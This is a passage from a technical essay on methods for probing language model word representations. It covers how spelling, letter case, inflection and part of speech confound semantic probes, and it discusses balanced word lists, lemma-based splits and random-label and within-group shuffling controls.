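Replacing the target with its lemma greatly improved the change scores in German but slightly lowered them in English. One reason may be that German spelling changed between the two periods. *Ackergerät*, a farm implement, often appears as *Ackergeräth* in the older texts. If the algorithm puts the two spellings in different clusters, most old uses end up in one cluster and most new uses in the other, so the word seems to have changed meaning. Laicher and colleagues saw this split when they inspected the clusters by hand. Using the lemma gives every occurrence the same spelling.

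Spelling reform can't be the whole explanation, though. At layer 12, replacing the target word with its lemma lowered the match between the German clusters and the two periods only from 0.110 to 0.096. Inflection may also have played a part. If a word occurs more often in the plural in one period, separate clusters of singulars and plurals will look like a change of meaning, even without any old spellings.

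The English clusters followed word form too, but clusters of singulars and plurals distort the change scores only if the mix of word forms differs between periods. A separate analysis suggests that this was a smaller problem in English. Laicher and colleagues scored change by the average distance between old and new uses, without clustering, and measured how strongly the scores correlated with word form. When they averaged layers 1 and 12, the correlation was 0.613 in English and 0.554 in German. With the last four layers, it fell to 0.068 in English but only to 0.292 in German. Those layers had little bias to remove in English, so substituting the lemma could help little, and it still made many sentences ungrammatical.

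The drop in English is also too small to interpret with confidence. The data cover only about forty English words, and a rank correlation from so few has a standard error of about 0.16, several times the difference between 0.205 and 0.168. The English clusters matched the human senses better after the change. The German gain of 0.5 is much harder to attribute to chance, and a different measure, the distance between a word's average vectors in the two periods, also improved from 0.472 to 0.755 at layer 12.

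### What a single wrong letter does

Changing a word's spelling can also change its vector, even when the intended word stays the same. In *Semantics or spelling?*, Matthews, Starr and van Schijndel (2024) took 68,725 distinct words of more than three letters from Wikipedia text. They replaced one letter in each with a random letter of the same case, so that *contenders*, for example, became *contelders*. They then compared the vectors of the original and edited words in BERT, GPT-2 and three other families of models, first with the word alone and then in the same 100-word passage. A word's vector was the average of its token vectors at the final layer.

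Matthews and colleagues used two measures of similarity because the more common one, cosine similarity, can be misleading. Suppose two vectors of 768 numbers both have 100 in the first position and unrelated values of 1 or −1 everywhere else. Their cosine similarity is about 0.93, although only the first number is reliably the same in both. Language models often produce a few very large values like this. For the second measure, they ranked the numbers within each vector and correlated the ranks, which limits the influence of any single number.

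For words that were originally a single token, the rank correlation between the original and edited vectors was only 0.2 to 0.5 without context, even in models where the cosine was close to 1. In a 100-word passage, the correlation averaged about 0.5. Context raised it noticeably in BERT and XLNet but had almost no effect in RoBERTa, BLOOM and the larger versions of GPT-2. The vectors of words that were originally split into many tokens changed much less, and similarities approached 1 for the longest words.

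Tokenisation explains this pattern well. BERT splits *contenders* into *contender* and *s*, but *contelders* into *con*, *tel* and *ders*, so the two words have no tokens in common. A word already split into many tokens is more likely to keep some of them when its spelling changes. Most English words are only one or two tokens long, so they are among the most sensitive to such changes.

A rank correlation of 0.5 doesn't mean that half of a word's meaning is gone, although Matthews and colleagues interpret the result as a loss of 40% to 60% of its semantic identity. The vectors also encode spelling and grammar, and a linear probe might still predict the same concreteness rating from a word's vector before and after a letter swap. Some swaps turn one word into another, such as *form* into *farm*, so the vector should change. Tikhomirova and Wulff also found that the final layer is not the best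 place to look for meaning.

The experiment kept letter case fixed, so it shows the effect of unfamiliar strings, not of capitalisation. *Running* should be less disruptive than a typing error, because it is a common token in the training data. Words in full capitals are more like the misspelled words, because they are often split into fragments that rarely occur in that order.

### Capitals in recent models

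Letter case also affects models much newer than BERT and GPT-2. Dillitzer and colleagues changed only the capitals in test questions and passages for thirteen models, including versions of Llama 3, Gemma 2 to 4, Qwen and OpenAI's gpt-oss, and looked at how the models' attention changed. Attention is the step in which each token draws information from other tokens, with weights that set how much comes from each.

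In Qwen2.5-7B, putting the answer to a question in full capitals raised the average attention weight on it by about 2 percentage points. Alternating capitals (*rUnNiNg*) raised it by up to 2.8 points. Adding an initial capital or lower-casing the entire text usually changed it by less than 0.4 points. This suggests that lower-casing interferes less with how the model processes a sentence than full capitals do, though a probe may still detect a capital that barely changes attention.

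Capitals also changed the models' answers. Llama 3.1 8B got 29.6% of the questions right on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam. Its score rose to 44.4% when Dillitzer and colleagues put the correct answer in capitals and everything else in lower case. The model therefore uses letter case, but it may just take capitals as a sign that a passage is important, so the experiment doesn't show that it treats a capital as part of a word's meaning.

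At layer 24, the average cosine similarity to the vectors from normally written text was 0.496 when the target was in full capitals and 0.341 when its capitals alternated. These figures are hard to interpret because changing the capitals often changes the number of tokens, so a token-by-token comparison may match up different parts of a word. It would also help to know how similar the vectors of two unrelated words are at the same layer.

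Two further claims in the study are doubtful. The first is that capitals hardly affect models trained to reason at length. But Qwen3-4B-Thinking scored 3.7% on MMLU-Pro and gpt-oss-20B scored 0.3%, both far worse than guessing. The test setup presumably failed to collect their answers properly, in which case the scores can't be used to measure the effect of capitals. The second claim is that the effect on attention persists in sentences where changing the case leaves every token the same. If the tokens were identical, the model would receive the same input, so its attention couldn't change.

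### Normalising the text

A researcher can try to remove these influences by editing the text before the model processes it or by choosing a model that ignores capitals, though the two methods remove different things.

| Method | What it removes | What it can damage |
|---|---|---|
| Lower-case all the text | Capitals on names, sentence openings and German nouns | Names that look like ordinary words, such as *Turkey* |
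| Lower-case only the target | The target's own capitals | The target, if it is a name |
| Use the lemma of the target | The target's endings and old spellings | Agreement with the sentence, and meanings tied to the plural |
| Use lemmas for all the text | Endings and old spellings everywhere | Much of the grammar that the model uses as context |
| Use an uncased model | Capitals in both training and testing | The link to the cased model under study |

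Lower-casing everything is the simplest method, and it seems to work even on models that distinguish capitals. *To Case or Not to Case* (2026) studied versions of BERT that turn a search query into a weighted list of words from their vocabulary. After lower-casing, capitalised words made up less than 1% of the output. Even without lower-casing, the models turned a capitalised word into a lower-case one more often than into another capitalised one, which suggests that they had learned to connect the two forms. But most of the queries were already in lower case, so these models may have been unusually good at connecting them.

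Lower-casing affects names most. *Turkey* becomes the bird, *May* an auxiliary verb and *US* a pronoun, and the model has only the context to tell them apart. Lower-casing can also split a name into several tokens. In *What do tokens know about their characters and how do they know*, *PlayStation* is a single token after a space, while *playstation* becomes *play* and *station*. A probe for "place" or "company" may therefore do worse on lower-case text either because it relied on capitals or because the model no longer recognised the names. Comparing the drop in performance for ambiguous names such as *Turkey* with the drop for unambiguous ones such as *Portugal* would help to separate these explanations.

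If the probe does just as well on lower-case text, it doesn't need capitals. But it may still rely on whether a word is a proper noun, which the model can often infer from the word itself or from a neighbouring *mr* or *in*. To rule that out, the researcher has to compare proper nouns with other proper nouns.

Lower-casing only the target leaves the other names in the sentence intact, which gives the model more normal context, but it can produce odd input, such as a sentence that begins with a small letter. For common nouns in English, the researcher can avoid editing by using only sentences in which the word already appears in lower case and averaging its vectors over those. This doesn't work for names or for German nouns.

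Replacing words with their lemmas removes endings, which lower-casing leaves in place. Laicher and colleagues found that replacing only the target word usually worked better than replacing every word. In German, the clusters at layer 12 gave change scores much closer to the human ones when only the target was replaced. In Swedish, the result for the measure based on average distances fell from 0.529 to 0.214 when every word was replaced, but only to 0.505 when just the target was. BERT was trained on ordinary sentences, so text made up entirely of dictionary forms is unlike its training data.

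Replacing a word with its lemma can remove meaning. In "she put on her glasses", the plural ending distinguishes spectacles from the material, and *glass* would blur the difference. Lemmatising also doesn't remove part of speech or the influence of neighbouring words, which caused the false alarm for *traditionally* in the corpus that Kutuzov and colleagues had lemmatised.

An uncased model avoids the problem of unfamiliar input, since its training text was in lower case too. The original uncased BERT also strips accents, which in German makes *schon* (already) and *schön* (beautiful) the same string. The larger drawback is that its weights differ from those of the cased model. If a probe does well on uncased BERT, a model can learn the property without capitals, but a probe on cased BERT could still be relying on them. To find out, researchers have to test the cased model with the same words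 in more than one letter case.

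## Matching and splitting the word list

Instead of editing the text, researchers can choose the word list so that neither part of speech nor letter case helps predict the semantic label.

### One part of speech at a time

The simplest such list contains only one part of speech. Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, trained probes only on nouns to predict how two words are related, for example whether one names a part of the other. Their nouns came from SemCor, a set of American texts in which people have marked the WordNet sense of each content word. They left out names, abbreviations and the first word of every sentence. They dropped first words to give left-to-right models some context, but leaving out both these and names also removes most capitalised words in English. They still had 68,228 occurrences of 8,159 lemmas.

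Researchers can divide a mixed list into classes and use a separate probe for each. For example, each 4,000-word sample that Tikhomirova and Wulff drew would yield about 2,100 nouns but only about 900 verbs.

*Exploring Concreteness Through a Figurative Lens* uses separate probes for nouns and verbs. For the noun probe, the researchers collected 25,000 Wikipedia sentences containing 15,853 different nouns. They gave each sentence to four models with 8 to 20 billion parameters, followed by a question about how concrete the noun was in that sentence. They took the representation of the prompt's last token because it could draw on the whole sentence. They then trained a small neural network to predict, from this representation, the concreteness rating that people had given the noun.

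The researchers tested the probe on 500 pairs of sentences that GPT-5.1 wrote and two people checked. Each pair used a very concrete noun once literally and once figuratively, such as a broken *window* and a *window* into a company's plans. From layer 2 onwards, the average prediction was above the nouns' concreteness ratings for literal uses and below them for figurative uses. *Window* is a lower-case noun in both sentences, so part of speech and letter case can't explain the difference. The surrounding words might explain it, because the figurative sentences tend to be about abstract matters such as policies and careers. Testing literal sentences on the same topics, such as one about a minister standing by a window to discuss a policy, would help to rule this out.

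For verbs, the researchers trained a new probe and tested it on pairs such as grasping a ball and grasping an opportunity. In Llama-3.1-8B, the literal uses again scored higher at every layer, but the gap was smaller than for nouns and narrowed after the early layers. The researchers attribute the smaller gap to figurative use changing the concreteness of verbs less. But concreteness ratings also vary less for verbs (standard deviation 0.76) than for nouns (1.01). A probe trained on a narrower range of ratings tends to make a narrower range of predictions, which could by itself shrink the gap by about a quarter. Dividing each gap by the standard deviation of its ratings would make the noun and verb gaps easier to compare.

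### Balancing several classes

To keep several parts of speech in one list, a researcher can balance the semantic labels within each combination of part of speech and letter case:

1. Record each word's part of speech and letter case, and remove words with no clear main class. For their word pairs, Hill and colleagues required at least 75% of a word's uses in a large British corpus to have the same part of speech.
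2. Sort the words into cells, such as lower-case nouns, capitalised nouns and lower-case verbs.
3. In each cell, count the words with each semantic label and find the smallest count.
4. Draw that many words at random for every label in the cell.
5. Compare the labels on properties that the procedure did not balance, such as frequency and length.
6. Repeat the draw several times and average the probe's scores, so that the result doesn't depend on one selection.

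If cell $g$ has $N_{gk}$ words with label $k$, the procedure keeps $n_g=\min_k N_{gk}$ words for each label. With $K$ labels, the final list has $K\sum_g n_g$ words. The 1,000-word example would shrink to 600. The 6,713 nouns and verbs that Tater and colleagues sorted by concreteness would shrink to about 4,600, with roughly 2,000 nouns and 300 verbs in each of the concrete and abstract groups. The list can still contain more nouns than verbs, as long as both groups have the same mix of nouns and verbs.

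A researcher can divide a continuous label into bands. Hill and colleagues sorted their pairs into four classes by the concreteness of the first word and the difference in concreteness between the two words. They then sampled the four classes equally within the 666 noun pairs, 222 verb pairs and 111 adjective pairs. They dropped every pair with a capital letter, such as *Mexico* and *sun*.

Balancing part of speech and letter case separately is not enough. Suppose the concrete words are 50 capitalised nouns and 50 lower-case verbs, while the abstract words are 50 lower-case nouns and 50 capitalised verbs. Both groups are half nouns and half capitalised, so neither property alone predicts the label, but together they predict it perfectly. Even a probe that detected only capitalised nouns could label those concrete and everything else abstract, and be right for 75% of the words. Schwartz and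 Stanovsky (2022) similarly argue in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* that balancing every single word in the data used to train language systems would still leave correlations that powerful models can exploit.

The procedure sometimes leaves no words. In a list of people's names and common nouns for objects, every cell contains only one label, so the smallest count in each cell is zero. The researcher then has to add common nouns for people or brand names for objects.

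### Matching words in pairs

Properties such as frequency and length take many values, so sorting words into cells by all of them would leave most cells nearly empty. Pairwise matching avoids this. *Using Monte-Carlo simulation to test predictions about the time-course*, a study of reading, describes a program that picks a word at random from one group, scores every word in the other group on how well it matches, and pairs the first word with the best match. Some differences can rule out a candidate.

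For a concreteness probe, a researcher could rule out candidates with a different part of speech or letter case and score the rest by

$$d(a,b)=\frac{|f_a-f_b|}{s_f}+\frac{|l_a-l_b|}{s_l},$$

where $f$ is the logarithm of a word's frequency, $l$ is its length, and $s_f$ and $s_l$ are the standard deviations of these properties. *Hammer* would then get an abstract, lower-case noun of similar frequency and length as its partner. Software can automate much of this. Taylor, Beith and Sereno (2020), in *LexOPS*, present a free tool with a built-in database of English words, and report that its lists are generally better controlled than those in existing studies.

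Sassenhagen and Alday (2016), in *A common misapplication of statistical inference*, found that researchers very commonly check a match with a significance test and treat a non-significant difference as proof that the groups are equal. They consider this a mistake. Significance tests are for drawing conclusions about a wider population, but a probe can exploit any difference between the words on the list.

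For example, suppose abstract words are on average one letter longer than concrete ones, with a standard deviation of two letters in each group. With 20 words per group, the difference is not significant ($t\approx1.6$). With 200 words per group, it is highly significant ($t=5$). If the lengths are roughly normally distributed, a rule based only on length would classify about 60% of the words correctly in both cases. The size of the difference, here half a standard deviation, is therefore more informative than the significance test.

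### A balanced test of how many senses a word has

Garí Soler and Apidianaki (2021), in *Let's Play Mono-Poly*, tested whether BERT's representations reflect how many senses a word has. They expected the vectors of a word with one sense to be more alike across sentences than those of a word with many. For each word they took ten sentences from SemCor and calculated the average similarity between its occurrences at each layer:

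$$\text{SelfSim}_\ell(w)=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\ne j}\cos(h_{\ell i},h_{\ell j}),\qquad n=10.$$

Here $h_{\ell i}$ is the word's representation in sentence $i$ at layer $\ell$. A word with the same vector in every sentence would score 1.

Garí Soler and Apidianaki first compared 418 words that have one sense with 418 that have several. For the second group, they made three sets of sentences: one spread over the word's senses, one sampled at random, and one using only a single sense. Words with one sense had the highest average similarity at every layer. Among words with several senses, similarity was highest in the single-sense sentences and lowest in those spread over the senses. The choice of sentences therefore affected similarity, but the two groups still differed when every sentence used a word in the same sense. The researchers concluded that BERT had learned about the words' other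 senses in training.

The comparison used uncased BERT. With the cased model, similarities were higher overall and the differences between groups were smaller. Garí Soler and Apidianaki suggest that the cased model has sparser information about each word, because its vocabulary contains many tokens both with and without a capital. The vocabulary is also smaller (about 29,000 tokens compared with 30,500) and has more tokens that are only parts of words. They did not test this explanation. Having both *Room* and *room* among a word's ten sentences probably isn't the main cause, since that should make the vectors less similar. Unrelated words may also have more similar vectors in the cased model, which would raise all the scores.

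Words with several senses were then divided into three groups: 551 words with two or three senses, 663 with four to six, and 551 with more than six. Average similarity fell as the number of senses rose. But the groups also differed in part of speech and frequency. Verbs, which had the lowest similarity of any part of speech, made up only 10.8% of the words with one sense. The words with one sense were also much rarer than the others.

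To control for part of speech, Garí Soler and Apidianaki cut every group to 314 words, made up of 198 nouns, 45 verbs, 64 adjectives and 7 adverbs. The group with the fewest words for each part of speech determined these numbers. Only about 45 verbs had one sense, for example, and only about seven adverbs had more than six. In a separate test, they balanced the groups over four frequency ranges, which left 240 words in each group.

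In BERT, the groups stayed in the same order in both tests. The differences between them became less clear but were still statistically significant at most layers. So neither part of speech nor frequency alone can explain the order. A combination of the two still might, because each test controlled for only one of them and the groups could still differ in the other.

After balancing, the older models ELMo and context2vec still separated words with one sense from words with several, but no longer showed significant differences between words with few senses and words with many. These models may have relied on part of speech and frequency, or the smaller groups may have made real differences harder to detect. Cutting a group from 551 words to 314 increases the standard error of its average by about a third. Repeating the test on random, unbalanced groups of 314 words would show how much of the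 loss comes from group size alone.

Results in other languages were weaker. French and Spanish BERT kept all the distinctions in at least one layer after balancing for part of speech. After balancing for frequency, they mostly distinguished only words with one sense from words with several. Greek BERT could no longer order the groups correctly after balancing for frequency.

Garí Soler and Apidianaki also trained classifiers to predict whether a word has several senses and which of the four groups it belongs to. The classifiers received either all 45 similarities between pairs of a word's occurrences or the average of those similarities. The table gives the better English result for each model.

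| Information given to the classifier | One sense or several | Four groups |
|---|---|---|
| BERT similarities | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Multilingual BERT similarities | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| ELMo similarities | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| context2vec similarities | 0.61 | 0.34 |
| Word frequency only | 0.77 | 0.41 |
| None (always the same answer) | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The words in the first task were not balanced for frequency, and a classifier given only each word's frequency scored 0.77, nearly matching BERT's 0.79. The difference is two or three of the 126 test words, too few to show that BERT's similarities are more informative. In the four-group task BERT led by about 20 of 252 words, which is better evidence. The balanced comparisons are more convincing than the classifiers because they test whether differences remain between words of similar frequency.

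### Keeping lemmas apart

Even on a balanced list, a probe can score well by memorising words. *Body* and *bodies* usually have the same semantic label and similar vectors, so a probe trained on one can label the other without learning anything general. To prevent this, researchers split the data by lemma, so that every form and occurrence of a lemma falls in the same set, either training or test. Garí Soler and Apidianaki did this for their classifiers.

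If the data consist of word pairs, some pairs will have one word in the training set and the other in the test set. Cao and colleagues discarded these pairs, so if *body* and *leg* formed a training pair, no test pair contained *body*, *bodies*, *leg* or *legs*. With 80% of the lemmas in training and pairs formed at random, about 32% of the pairs would be discarded.

The choice of split can change a study's conclusion. In *On the Systematicity of Probing Contextualized Word Representations*, Ravichander, Hovy and colleagues (2020) trained a probe on BERT to judge whether one word names a category that includes another, as *building* does for *skyscraper*. The narrower words in the test, such as *skyscraper*, never appeared in training. Accuracy was 92.8% when the category words had appeared in training and 58.5% when they had not, with 50% expected by chance.

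The higher score still suggests that BERT's vectors separate buildings from other things, because the probe could classify specific words it had never seen. But the probe apparently learned individual categories rather than the general relation between a word and its category, perhaps because the category words came from only nine broad classes. The right way to split the words therefore depends on the claim. Probing for "animal" requires new animals in the test, and probing for category membership in general also requires new categories.

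Shared lemmas inflate scores in other tasks too. Goldman, Guriel and Tsarfaty (2022), in *(Un)solving Morphological Inflection*, studied systems that produce inflected forms of words. When none of the test lemmas appeared in the training data, scores fell by about 10 points on average in languages with plenty of data, and by as much as 95 points in languages with little.

The study of literal and figurative nouns may have the same problem. Its 25,000 sentences cover 15,853 nouns, with at most 20 sentences per noun, so between 39% and 73% of the sentences must share their noun with another. The researchers describe an 80–20 split but do not mention keeping a noun's sentences together. When they also tested prompts containing the noun without its sentence, the correlation with human ratings was 0.98 in all four models. If they simply removed the sentences, repeated nouns would have produced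 identical prompts in training and testing, and memorisation could account for part of that correlation. Memorisation can't explain the gap between literal and figurative uses, because a memorised rating would be the same for both.

### What balancing costs

The most obvious drawback is that each added requirement shortens the word list. *When More Becomes Less* (2026), a study of how models respond to repeated words, started with 261 nouns balanced for concreteness and frequency. Keeping only single-token nouns left between 182 and 258, depending on the model, and only about 168 were single tokens in every model. Rare words are more likely to be split into several tokens, so this filter can undo the balance, and researchers should recheck it afterwards.

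Small cells also make it hard to draw conclusions about the words in them. With seven adverbs in a group, one error changes the accuracy for adverbs by 14 percentage points. If Garí Soler and Apidianaki had balanced part of speech and frequency together, this problem would have been worse, because they would have had to spread those adverbs over four frequency ranges.

The words left after matching may be unusual, so a probe's score on them may not hold for ordinary vocabulary. Words with one sense tend to be rare, so matching them in frequency with words that have many senses means choosing unusually common single-sense words and unusually rare many-sense words. Matching concrete and abstract nouns by length has a similar effect. Many abstract nouns are long because they have a suffix, so a matched list would favour *hope* over *responsibility*.

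Removing words with several parts of speech also loses many common words with many senses. If the labels apply to individual occurrences, a researcher can tag each occurrence and keep, for example, only the noun uses of *book*. This helps less with the existing concreteness ratings, because people rated the words without context. *Everyone Was Right* makes use of words with several parts of speech by comparing the noun and verb uses of *walk*, so that the word itself stays the same.

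Balancing more properties also increases the risk of over-control. Schwartz and Stanovsky warn that a fully balanced dataset could lose common sense and world knowledge along with the unwanted correlations. Sassenhagen and Alday suggest including the unwanted properties in a regression instead, which doesn't require discarding words.

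## Random-label controls and what they miss

A random-label control keeps all the words that balancing a word list would discard. Researchers train the same kind of probe a second time on random labels and compare the two scores. The comparison shows how much a probe can memorise, but it can't show whether the probe relies on meaning or grammar.

### The control task

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, developed the method for part-of-speech probes. Such a probe could score well by recognising each word and remembering its usual tag. It could learn that the vector for *walk* goes with "verb", to take an example from *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025), without learning anything general about verbs. A control task measures how well a probe can do this:

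1. Take the labels of the real task, here 45 part-of-speech tags.
2. Give each distinct word one of these tags at random. Hewitt and Liang drew common tags more often than rare ones, as in the real data.
3. Label every occurrence of the word with its random tag, whatever the sentence.
4. Train the same kind of probe on the same vectors with the random tags, and test it on new sentences.
5. Subtract its accuracy on the random tags from its accuracy on the real ones. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

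Random tags follow no rule, so a probe can only predict them by identifying each word and memorising its tag. It can't do this for words that were not in the training sentences, so its highest possible accuracy is the share of test occurrences whose words appeared in training, plus whatever it guesses correctly on the rest.

Hewitt and Liang tested several probes on the first layer of ELMo. The larger probe in the table is a small neural network with one hidden layer, usually with 1,000 units. The restricted versions reduce each vector to only ten numbers.

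| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Larger | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, restricted | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| Larger, restricted | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The linear and larger probes did equally well on the real tags. But the larger one could learn almost any assignment of tags to words, so its 97.3% accuracy is weaker evidence that ELMo's vectors encode part of speech. Restricting the probes barely lowered their accuracy and made them more selective. Dropout, however, a popular restriction that switches off random parts of a probe during training, slightly lowered the larger probe's selectivity, from 4.5 to 4.1.

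The two probes also made different mistakes. The larger one often labelled names ending in *-s*, such as *Systems* in *Environmental Systems Co.*, as plural proper nouns. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it combined signs of a plural with signs of a name, which the linear probe was less able to do.

Selectivity can also change how researchers compare layers. The linear probe scored 97.2% on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, but selectivity rose from 26.0 to 31.4 because accuracy on the random tags fell by more. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which may explain its small lead on the real tags. The control score therefore depends on the vectors as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) confirms this with a randomly initialised model. Control accuracy dropped substantially on that model for all three probing methods.

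### What a probe can memorise and what it does

A probe that can memorise random tags may still learn a general rule when there is one. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), Pimentel and colleagues object that control tasks don't much resemble natural language. *Love* is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag. The best strategy in the control task is therefore to memorise each word's tag, which can't resolve cases like *love* in the real task.

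*Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing* (2020) avoids this problem by using only real labels. The researchers split the training sentences at random into two halves and trained a probe on one. They then compared its accuracy on test words that occurred only in that half with its accuracy on test words that occurred only in the other. The random split makes the two groups of words comparable, so a gap in accuracy indicates memorising.

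They applied this to part of speech in a Czech-to-English translation model. With 30,000 training sentences, a linear probe on vectors that reflected the context scored 95.8% on seen words and 95.9% on unseen words. A larger probe scored 97.7% and 96.1%. Memorising was a much bigger problem with one fixed vector per word and only 50 training sentences, where the linear probe scored 98.5% on seen words and 74.3% on unseen words. Common words nearly always occur in both halves, so the method is of little use for them.

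These results come from a different model and language, but they suggest that low selectivity is a warning about a probe rather than proof that it memorised the real labels. Neither method can expose a confound, though. A concreteness probe that relies on part of speech does just as well on new words, because it can also detect which of those are nouns.

### Why a probe that reads only part of speech looks selective

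Researchers often take high selectivity to show more than that a probe resists memorising. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on how AI models work internally, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that high selectivity indicates that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property". Elsewhere they warn that probes can succeed by detecting something that merely correlates with the property, which the control task doesn't rule out.

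In the 1,000-word example, where nouns are more common among the concrete words, a probe that reads only part of speech scores 70%. Shuffling the labels over the whole list breaks their link to part of speech as well as to meaning. About half the nouns and half the other words are then labelled concrete, so part of speech no longer helps and the probe scores about 50%. Its selectivity is 20 points, the same as for a probe that ignored part of speech and detected concreteness with 70% accuracy.

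When each word has only one vector, a random-label control can't detect memorising. The test words are all new, so no probe, however large, can use the training data to predict their random labels better than chance. Selectivity is then the real score minus chance. The control also misses memorised lemmas, because *body* and *bodies* get unrelated random labels. If the word list is badly split, with *body* in the training set and *bodies* in the test set, a probe that had only memorised lemmas would therefore look selective.

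### Shuffling within each part of speech

The solution is to shuffle the labels separately within the nouns and within the other words. In the example, 400 of the 600 nouns are still labelled concrete, and 300 of the 400 other words are still labelled abstract. The probe that uses only part of speech scores 70% again, so its selectivity is zero.

*Using permutations to detect, quantify and correct for confounding* (Chaibub Neto, 2018) describes this method for medical data. Suppose an algorithm learns to diagnose Parkinson's disease from how people walk, and most of the patients in the data are men while most of the healthy people are women. The algorithm could score well by recognising men. To check for this, a researcher splits the data into training and test sets, shuffles the diagnoses separately among the men and among the women in each set, retrains the algorithm and scores it. Repeating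 this many times shows how well the algorithm can score using sex alone. The p-value is the share of shuffles for which the algorithm scores at least as well as it does with the real diagnoses.

Chaibub Neto tried the method on simulated data, with scores on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In one simulation, the features reflected only the confound. The algorithm scored about 0.75 with the real labels, which was within the range of its scores with shuffled labels (p = 0.59). In another, the features reflected both the disease and a strong confound. The algorithm scored about 0.9 with shuffled labels but about 0.98 with the real ones, so it had also learned something about the disease.

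For word vectors, the size of the difference needs careful interpretation. The table shows what an ideal probe would score in the 1,000-word example, ignoring random variation. The "sign of concreteness" is a signal in the vectors that is correct for 70% of the words in every group.

| What the vectors contain | Real labels | Shuffled over all words | Shuffled within each part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
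| Only part of speech | 70% | 50% | 70% |
| Only a sign of concreteness | 70% | 50% | 53% |
| Both | 72% | 50% | 70% |

In the second row, the stricter control scores slightly above chance because concrete words are more often nouns, which makes a sign of concreteness also a weak sign that a word is a noun. The third row is the most realistic, since language models nearly always encode part of speech. Here the sign of concreteness adds only two points, although it is as reliable as before. Three quarters of the words that aren't nouns are abstract, so "abstract" remains the best guess for them even when the sign points to "concrete".

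Accuracy doesn't capture this information because it counts only the final guess. A better measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which Chaibub Neto also used. It is how often the probe ranks a random concrete word above a random abstract one, with ties counting as half. In the third row, the AUC is 0.79 for the real labels and 0.70 after shuffling them within each part of speech. A small gap in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the vectors contain little beyond grammar.

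For covariance, which measures how far two quantities vary together, subtracting the shuffled result gives exactly the right adjustment. Let $X$ be one number in the vector, $Y$ the concreteness rating, $C$ the part of speech and $Y^*$ the rating after shuffling within each part of speech. Chaibub Neto proves that

$$\operatorname{pCov}(X,Y\mid C)=\operatorname{Cov}(X,Y)-\mathbb{E}\left[\operatorname{Cov}(X,Y^*)\right].$$

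The left side is the partial covariance, the covariance that remains after adjusting for part of speech. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all possible shuffles.

### Adding letter case

Chaibub Neto combines several confounds into one, so age and sex become groups such as "young male" and "senior female". For words, the groups would be lower-case nouns, capitalised nouns, lower-case verbs and so on.

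Shuffling the labels within each part of speech and then separately within each letter case would not be enough. In the earlier list, the concrete words are 50 capitalised nouns and 50 lower-case verbs, and the abstract words are 50 lower-case nouns and 50 capitalised verbs. A probe that combines part of speech and letter case scores 100%. Shuffling within each part of speech mixes the labels of capitalised and lower-case words, so the score falls to about 50%. Shuffling within each letter case has the same effect. The probe therefore looks highly selective in both tests, even though it doesn't use meaning.

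Shuffling labels within the four combined groups changes nothing, because every word in a group has the same label. Selectivity is then zero even for a probe that recognises concreteness perfectly. No control can separate grammar from meaning on such a list. Researchers should report how many words belong to groups that contain more than one label, because a control can separate the two only on those words.

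Shuffling labels within groups controls only for the properties that define the groups. A probe could still score higher on the real labels than on the shuffled ones by separating count nouns from mass nouns, or words with a suffix from words without one. Researchers can also group words by these properties and by bands of frequency or length, but wide bands leave some of the confound in place and narrow ones leave few words to shuffle. When each occurrence of a word has its own label, a group can consist of one word's occurrences, which controls for every property of the word that stays the same across sentences.

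### Fifty-eight word properties in ten models

Tikhomirova and Wulff used selectivity as their main measure. They shuffled the ratings across all the words in each random subset, retrained the probe and subtracted the resulting $R^2$ from the $R^2$ obtained with the real ratings. They describe this as "isolating information specifically aligned with the feature of interest". But 52% of the words on their full list are nouns, 22% verbs and 19% adjectives, and the shuffle moves ratings between these classes.

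The effect could be large for concreteness. If their list resembles the vocabulary that Strik Lievers and colleagues studied, a probe that read only part of speech would have an $R^2$ of about 0.26. Its selectivity would be even higher, because the shuffled-label scores were all negative.

The negative scores cause a separate problem. A probe trained on shuffled ratings picks up accidental patterns, which make its predictions worse than guessing the mean. The worse its predictions are, the more subtracting its score raises selectivity. Suppose two layers both have a real $R^2$ of 0.40, but their shuffled scores are −0.05 and −0.35. Their selectivities are 0.45 and 0.75, although the probe predicts the ratings equally well from both. This difference in selectivity doesn't show that the second layer holds more information about the property, though one could defend the subtraction as compensation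 for accidental patterns, which probably lower the real score too.

The evidence that the last layers are a poor place to look for word meaning is strong for left-to-right models, but for encoders it depends on whether the measure is selectivity or plain $R^2$. In left-to-right models, the best layer was in the last fifth of the model in fewer than 1% of cases by either measure. In encoders, the figure was 7% with selectivity but 30% with plain $R^2$. An even spread of best layers through the model would give 20%. The encoders' last layers did score lower than the best layer on average, by 0.054 in selectivity and 0.027 in plain $R^2$.

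Giving the model a context improved selectivity and plain $R^2$ by similar amounts, with median improvements of 0.112 and 0.106 over a word on its own. Part of this improvement could be grammatical, because ordinary sentences show the model whether a word is being used as a noun or a verb, which may make part of speech easier to read as well as meaning. Comparing the improvement before and after shuffling within each part of speech would help to separate grammar from meaning.

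Tikhomirova and Wulff also found that the order in which properties become easiest to read is broadly similar across models. Frequency peaks in early layers, while valence and concreteness peak later. They summarised each property by its average depth, weighted by selectivity, and compared these depths between models. With vectors averaged over 50 sentences, the rank correlation was above 0.30 for every pair of models and reached more than 0.70 between models of the same type. The similarity remained when they left out frequency and the related measures of how varied a word's contexts are.

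The study reports no control for part of speech or letter case in its limitations section or appendix. The shuffled-label control supports the conclusion that the vectors predict the probed properties better than chance, but it can't show how much of the prediction would remain among nouns alone.

### Inflection and word identity in newer models

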